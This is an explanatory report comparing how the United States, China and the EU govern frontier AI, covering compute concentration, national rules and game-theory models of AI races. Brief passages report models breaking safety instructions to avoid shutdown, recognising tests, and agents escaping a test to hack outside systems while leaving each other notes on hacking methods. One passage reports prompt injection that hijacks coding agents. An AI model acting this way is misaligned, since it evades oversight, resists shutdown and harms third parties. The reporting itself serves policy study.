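# Cooperation between governments and companies in the United States, China and Europe on governing powerful AI

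## What needs governing, and who can do it?

AI governance is the set of laws, promises, tests and agreements people use to decide what AI systems may do and who is responsible for them. Most AI needs no international arrangement, because a national regulator can deal with a spam filter or a program that reads X-rays. The small class of very capable general-purpose systems is harder to govern. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems, and people use them almost everywhere. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts created by the UN General Assembly. The governments with authority over these companies are rivals or uneasy allies.

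### Frontier models and the few who can build them

A frontier model is among the most generally capable AI models of its time. Developers first train a very large neural network on text, images and computer code, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the model's weights) until it predicts that material well. Further training, much of it on tasks that a computer can grade, produces a system that answers questions, writes software or works as an agent. An agent plans and carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision.

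The finished weights are a set of files. A company that keeps them on its own servers can monitor how people use the model and cut off a customer. If it publishes them, making the model "open-weight", it cannot get them back.

The main barrier to building a frontier model is compute, meaning the chips and the calculations run on them. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by the American company xAI, with 200,000 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it needed as much power as 250,000 households. By November 2026 its successor, Colossus 2, had the capacity of 1.5 million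 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measure.

OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Universities and public laboratories have fallen far behind companies, whose share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues.

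Money is not enough for such a project, because the people who know how to run one are also scarce. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* estimates that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and hardware for 47–67%.

### How concentrated the field is

According to the UN panel, whose figures are the most quoted, the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The panel took these figures from the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, which runs to early 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, but they believe the overall distribution is representative.

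A newer estimate using a different method gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* cites an Oxford University count of AI computing hubs by the home country of the company that runs them, and American companies are well ahead there too.

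| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| AI computing hubs, by operator's home country | 87 | 39 | 6 (European companies only) | GZERO Media |

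The American lead in computing power is clear, but China's exact share is uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound, since China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total.

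The location of computing capacity is also a poor guide to who controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, and Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The supply chain for the chips is even more concentrated. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a single company has 80% or more of the world market at several steps: ASML of the Netherlands in the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan in leading-edge manufacturing and Nvidia in design.

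Compute is an imperfect guide to a country's ability to build advanced AI, though. China had about a fifth as much compute as the United States on the panel's figures, but it produced more than half as many notable models, and its best open-weight models are only months behind the best American models. An arrangement among American companies alone would therefore leave out close Chinese competitors.

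### Dangers that cross borders

Cyberattack is the best documented of these dangers. Computers everywhere run the same operating systems and browsers, so a flaw that a model finds in one country exposes machines in all the others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes developers' tests of a new generation of models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the spring of 2026. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went from 20–30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Defenders found the flaws first in these cases, but an attacker could have used the same capability, and the developers gave only selected organisations access to the models.

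The panel is more guarded about biological weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and deploy an engineered pathogen, but the size of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. The case for international action is that disease crosses borders, so a country with strict rules for its own models would still be exposed to an outbreak that began with another country's model.

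AI agents that act outside their instructions also need governing. The length of software task that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, by one measure the panel cites, and longer tasks leave agents unsupervised for longer. In laboratory settings, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of good behaviour. Attackers have got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documentation or code. An agent with internet access can cause damage in a country whose government has no authority over the developer.

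The concern about military escalation, by contrast, rests on an argument about how crises unfold, not a measured risk. The General Assembly confined the panel to non-military matters, so its report does not assess the subject. The worry is that if rival armed forces rely on AI to spot threats and recommend responses, decisions will speed up, commanders will have less time to check an alarm, and one side's software error may provoke a real response from the other. Governments nonetheless treat military AI as a current issue. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the UN Secretary-General renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons in July 2026. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on them.

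### What companies hold and what governments hold

Frontier companies know their models better than anyone outside can. They design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and although the law requires some disclosures, government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Companies also employ the specialists, while most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to keep up. Companies can stop or restrict a release, as they did with the models that found the software flaws. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards with further training.

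Governments have powers that no company can acquire. They can pass laws that bind every developer on their territory, including unwilling ones. They can also send inspectors, demand documents, require licences for chip exports, and negotiate with other states.

Export licences show the strength and limits of such powers. American rules barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, but in early November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* described a gap that let Chinese companies rent them abroad. Moonshot was reportedly in talks to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe.

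Neither governments nor companies can govern powerful AI alone. A company can hold back a dangerous model, but it cannot make a competitor a few months behind do the same. It cannot inspect a foreign laboratory or make promises on its government's behalf, and it sets its own threshold for when a model is too dangerous, with no outside check. A government can compel disclosure, but it needs people who understand what they receive. Its inspectors also have no right of entry in a rival's territory, so American officials, for example, cannot inspect DeepSeek's offices in China.

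*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by CERRE, a European research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, points out that a state can monitor a few large firms more easily than many small ones, but that large firms are also better placed to capture the state. Governments also have interests of their own, because they buy AI for their armed forces and intelligence services. The American presidential memorandum of June 2026 that dealt with autonomous weapons also told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company may have reasons to distrust such a government both as its supervisor and as its customer.

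### Law, promise, standard and treaty

The tools for governing AI differ mainly in whom they bind and what happens to someone who ignores them.

A binding law applies whether or not a company agrees to it. The European Union's AI Act is the main example. It will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, to report serious incidents.

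A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to keep. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote and can change. The policy sets out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards Anthropic will have in place before it releases a model that reaches them.

A standard is an agreed written specification of how something is built, tested or managed. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, run a joint committee on AI, and one of its standards, ISO/IEC 22989, defines common terms for the field. Developers may ignore a standard unless a law, a contract or a customer requires them to follow it.

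Treaties bind states, and they bind companies only through the laws that each state makes or enforces at home. Tanner and colleagues report, for example, that twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which has a tentative seat in Shanghai. China presents it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is far from a limit on what anyone may build.

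### The United States, China and the European Union

The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), as well as Nvidia and the largest cloud companies. The federal government wants to stay ahead of China and spread American AI quickly, and CERRE sees it moving from a market-led approach towards state influence over the whole industry. The government's formal demands on developers remain light. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites them to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. California and New York have passed their own AI laws, creating an unresolved tension between the states and the federal government.

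China's best-known AI developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Huawei designs the leading domestic chips. According to CERRE, the state's aims have been steady since its 2017 AI development plan, and private firms are effectively subordinate to those aims. The state is now widening its focus from developing AI to include using it throughout the economy. Chips are China's weak point, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Abroad, China presents itself as the leader of an alternative set of institutions.

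The European Union has one notable AI developer, Mistral, which is based in Paris. Keynes's *Where is Europe's AI boom?* counts only one European model among the top 64 large language models. It puts the cost of catching up at roughly €800 billion over three years and suggests that the goal is unrealistic. The Union aims to protect safety and fundamental rights, limit private power through competition law and, increasingly, depend less on foreign technology. It has two things the other powers need: ASML's chipmaking machines and a large market whose rules foreign companies must follow to sell there. The United Kingdom, outside the Union, has no frontier company on the American scale, but it has a government body, the AI Security Institute, that tests advanced models.

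## How does each government get its AI companies to accept limits?

The federal government in Washington mostly asks companies to accept limits. California makes them write their own safety rules and can fine them for breaking those rules. The European Union sets conditions for selling in its market. China requires companies to register a chatbot before offering it to the public. It is the only one of these governments that makes companies wait for official approval, and its tests mainly check what a model says, not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

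### Washington's voluntary reviews

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 because of concerns about how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). An early draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Companies pushed for less, and the final limit is 30 days.

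The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", so officials may see it well before the public does. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous only in biology might not qualify. The order does not oblige developers to take part or to act on what the government finds.

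Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies a few days later. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Washington has kept its AI framework private, so accounts of its contents come from people familiar with a briefing on it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security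 environment, and even the developer's employees have limited access. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which would exclude the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry Washington most.

Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objects that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the secret process amounts to licensing in practice. Smaller developers worry that customers may come to prefer models that look government-approved. There is a reasonable case for keeping a hacking benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. The case for hiding which models the framework covers is weaker,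 because outsiders then cannot tell whether a company has ignored the framework.

The government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, under separate agreements with AI companies. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and officials have since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta is not listed in either group.

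By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. These evaluations are the best evidence that voluntary access can work, because companies handed over very sensitive products though no law required it.

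However, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

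### The White House Accord

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which their models got into outside systems during testing. Trump responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

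The accord has four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

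The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the Associated Press notes that his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so companies can choose their own examiners and pass very different tests. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reports, even though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

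Participants also disagree about whether more should follow the accord. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. The accord's text leaves open turning its measures into law.

A bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, would go further by requiring developers to submit covered models to the NSA for a 30-day review, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Two members of the House introduced the bill on 10 November 2026, and it will lapse if Congress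 does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

### California's enforceable promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is the strongest American law on frontier models that the report's main companies must follow. It turns a voluntary commitment into a binding one by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each company decides what its framework contains, within a list of topics set by the law, but the state's attorney general can sue if the company breaks it.

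The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- describe how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about it;
- publish a report with each new model, summarising the test results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of the risks from models that they use internally, normally every three months;
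- protect employees who report serious dangers.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, but waiting could leave people unprotected. California's SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence, and lets the government check it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

The law's weak points are its fines and its definition of an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage.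 The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which counts only if the behaviour materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

This gap soon affected a real case, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers later said the agents had left notes for one another in an internal software repository, sharing partial hacking methods and dividing up the work. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

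Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to propose changes. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents, independent checks of company frameworks, external evaluators at AI companies and an emergency "kill switch". Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that California published its recommendations for legislation on 18 November. Newsom has also signed two laws that create standards and a state registry for independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Those auditors could eventually carry out the outside checks that the White House Accord leaves to each company.

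### The European Union's conditions for market access

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models that may pose "systemic risks" must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model may pose such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

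The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts turns them into specific steps. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework, gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, and in many cases brings in outside evaluators. It must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten days.

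Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way, so the Code attracts companies by offering a predictable way to comply.

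The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the office can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, The Next Web reports. If documents do not settle a question, the office can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

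Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. In serious cases the office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost a large company more than the fine.

So far the office has preferred to talk with companies. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, European Commission officials call "technical compliance dialogues" their first choice and plan to use formal powers only where these fail. They also report that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. That is a good sign of cooperation, but the stronger powers are only four months old, and a dispute with a large American company would test them much harder than a dialogue does.

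The EU's Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since 2 December 2026, it has also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. It left the duties for frontier models in place, so a developer already has to manage the risks of its model, while a business that uses the model to screen job applicants, for example, does not have to follow the high-risk rules until December 2027.

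### China's registration system

China has no single AI law comparable to the EU's. The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), relies mainly on interim measures for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. These measures require a company to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before it opens a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any popular chatbot. The CAC's public list of registered services had 346 entries by the end of March 2025.

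Most of the testing concerns content. In a 2024 technical document, a Chinese standards committee told companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. Provincial officials can run their own tests before approving a service.

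Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Providers must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and embed hidden information about its origin in the file. Social media platforms must look for that hidden information and warn users when they find it.

Chinese authorities can order a company to correct a fault or suspend its service, and they can block a foreign service that breaks the rules. Since January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law has also allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations. The threat of closing a service is probably a stronger incentive than the fine. However, the interim measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public, so an accident like the one at OpenAI could happen before registration was due.

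For the most severe dangers, China relies on guidance and promises. The AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, recommends countermeasures against the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control, but it is not a law. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, made safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work.

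Like the White House Accord, these commitments specify neither a common test nor a penalty. Chinese guidance may influence companies more in practice, given the state's control over private companies, but outsiders have little evidence of how closely companies follow it.

### The systems side by side

| | US federal government | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | CAISI and the NSA, if the developer agrees; under the Accord, the company and an outside auditor | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | The developer, then officials during registration |
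| **When** | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; CAISI also tests after release | Before release; regular summaries for models in internal use | Before release and during the model's life | Before a service opens to the public |
| **Who learns of incidents** | No general duty to report AI incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The CAC, for serious cybersecurity incidents; regulators also receive reports of illegal content |
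| **What the public sees** | The Accord, but not the review framework | Safety frameworks and a report on each model | A summary of training content; sometimes summaries of safety documents | A list of registered services |
| **What follows a breach** | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction or recall of the model | Warnings, fines, suspension or blocking of the service |

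### One model in three markets

Suppose a large American company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to offer it in the United States, the EU and China. The Chinese release is hypothetical, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, but including it allows a direct comparison of the requirements.

The company could use the same calculation of its training compute in both California and Europe, since the model is above both thresholds. In China, registration depends on who can use the service and what influence it might have, not on training compute.

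The company could avoid the most repeated work in testing for dangerous capabilities. It could run one set of experiments on biological weapons and cyberattacks, describe them in full to the AI Office, and summarise them for California. SB 53 allows a company to put the summary in its system card, the document that developers usually publish with a new model. A report from an outside evaluator could support both filings and count towards the White House Accord. Chinese officials might find the same results useful, but the company would still have to run the content tests. American and European officials would have little use for those tests, except on some questions about discrimination or privacy.

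The federal results would be the hardest to reuse. The executive order lets officials share their assessments with developers, but the NSA's benchmark is classified, so the AI Office could not check how the agency reached its conclusion. European officials would probably have to repeat the test. They would have a similar problem with CAISI's results as long as the centre does not publish them.

Changes to the model would limit reuse further. If the company added political filters for the Chinese market, its American results on refusals might no longer describe the Chinese version. Any substantial change after the federal review would also require a new report in California.

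Suppose that, a month after release, an agent running on the model breaks into a European company's server and copies customer data, but nobody is hurt. Under the Code, the developer could have five days to tell the AI Office. It would probably not have to report to California, for the same reason that OpenAI did not, and no general federal rule would require a report. If the server were in China and the damage serious enough, the server's operator would have to tell the CAC within hours. The company could use the same logs and technical findings everywhere, but would have to file separately wherever a report was required. SB 53 lets California accept reports made under equally strict federal rules, but has no such provision for foreign rules.

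The developer of a Chinese open-weight model would register its own chatbot in China, but the American review framework would apparently not cover the model. The EU's systemic-risk duties would apply if the developer placed the model on the European market. California's law has no exemption for foreign developers, but the attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in the state. If the AI Office had the model withdrawn, copies already downloaded would remain in use.

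## When does it pay rivals to cooperate?

A government that slows its own AI companies suffers the drawbacks immediately, while its rivals may carry on as before. Whether restraint is worthwhile therefore depends on what the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, shows when each side can count on the other. That depends largely on how much a side gains by cheating and how soon the other finds out.

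### Why one round fails and many may not

Suppose the United States and China each promise to test frontier models thoroughly before release. Either can cheat by skipping tests to release sooner. The table shows what one country gets, in arbitrary units, in two games.

| This country's choice | Prisoner's dilemma, rival cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, rival cheats | Stag hunt, rival cooperates | Stag hunt, rival cheats |
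|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by cheating whatever its rival does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival cheats. Both countries therefore cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promises don't help, because a country that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

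Repetition can change this, since a country that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each country cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Let d be the weight a country puts on the next round compared with this one, so that at d = 0.9 a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

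d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The threat of later punishment sustains cooperation only if nobody knows which round is the last. No one can punish cheating in a known final round, so both sides cheat in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

The calculation also assumes that the victim notices cheating after one round. If cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, the cheater gets 5 in each of them and 1 in every round after that, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.5. If it goes unnoticed for four rounds, which is a year if each round lasts three months, d must be at least about 0.84.

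The weight d reflects both patience and the chance of another round. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each round that one side builds a system that ends the competition. Even a perfectly patient government then has a d of only 0.9. Seven rounds of hidden cheating would be enough to make cooperation fail, because 0.9^7 is about 0.48.

### When the problem is trust

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. With the payoffs in the table, a country does better to cooperate if its rival cooperates (4 against 3) and to cheat if its rival cheats (2 against 0), so mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are both stable.

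Each country's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it thinks the rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 4p and cheating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Cooperating makes sense only if p is at least two-thirds. A government that is 60% sure of its rival expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from cheating, so it cheats, even if both governments would rather cooperate. Reassurance can solve this problem without any punishment, but it would achieve nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

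### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the temptation to cut corners on safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster for a losing team.

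In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. These effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

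Setting µ = 1, so that capability and safety matter equally, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

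The percentages follow from the assumptions, so they are not forecasts, but the direction of the effects is informative. Less hostility between teams makes the race safer, and so, in most cases, does having fewer teams. More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

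*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. It adds a measure of "decisiveness", which sets how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and 99% when it is 50. In this model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

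They also found that openness about capabilities usually lowers the risk compared with each side knowing only its own. Rivals compete less when they discover that one is far ahead. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The effect reverses in a very decisive race, where a small lead decides the outcome, because rivals who find that they are close give up safety to win. Sharing test results could therefore intensify such a race, though it could calm an ordinary one.

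In these models, every team races and chooses only how carefully to do so. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a cautious and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of being first.

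Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 1 would put them in the prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 would put them in the coordination game.

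Abraham and colleagues also studied a repeated version of the game, which ends whenever AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A widespread belief that AGI is close would weaken cooperation, because there may be no later round to punish cheating. Root (2026) reaches more pessimistic results in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the United States and China. His basic game ends in mutual sabotage, and repetition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds accumulating shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control.

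### Does a shared catastrophe restrain a race?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a large enough danger can make it in a country's own interest to stop racing. In their model, a country that races to build AI far beyond human ability faces a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a country that pauses to work on safety avoids that risk. They measure the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

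For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds for the cost. Below about 1.6, both countries race. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause too. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. When one country is well ahead, another possible result is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

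The LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar result with simpler assumptions. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. In the essay's model, this threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose to the rival.

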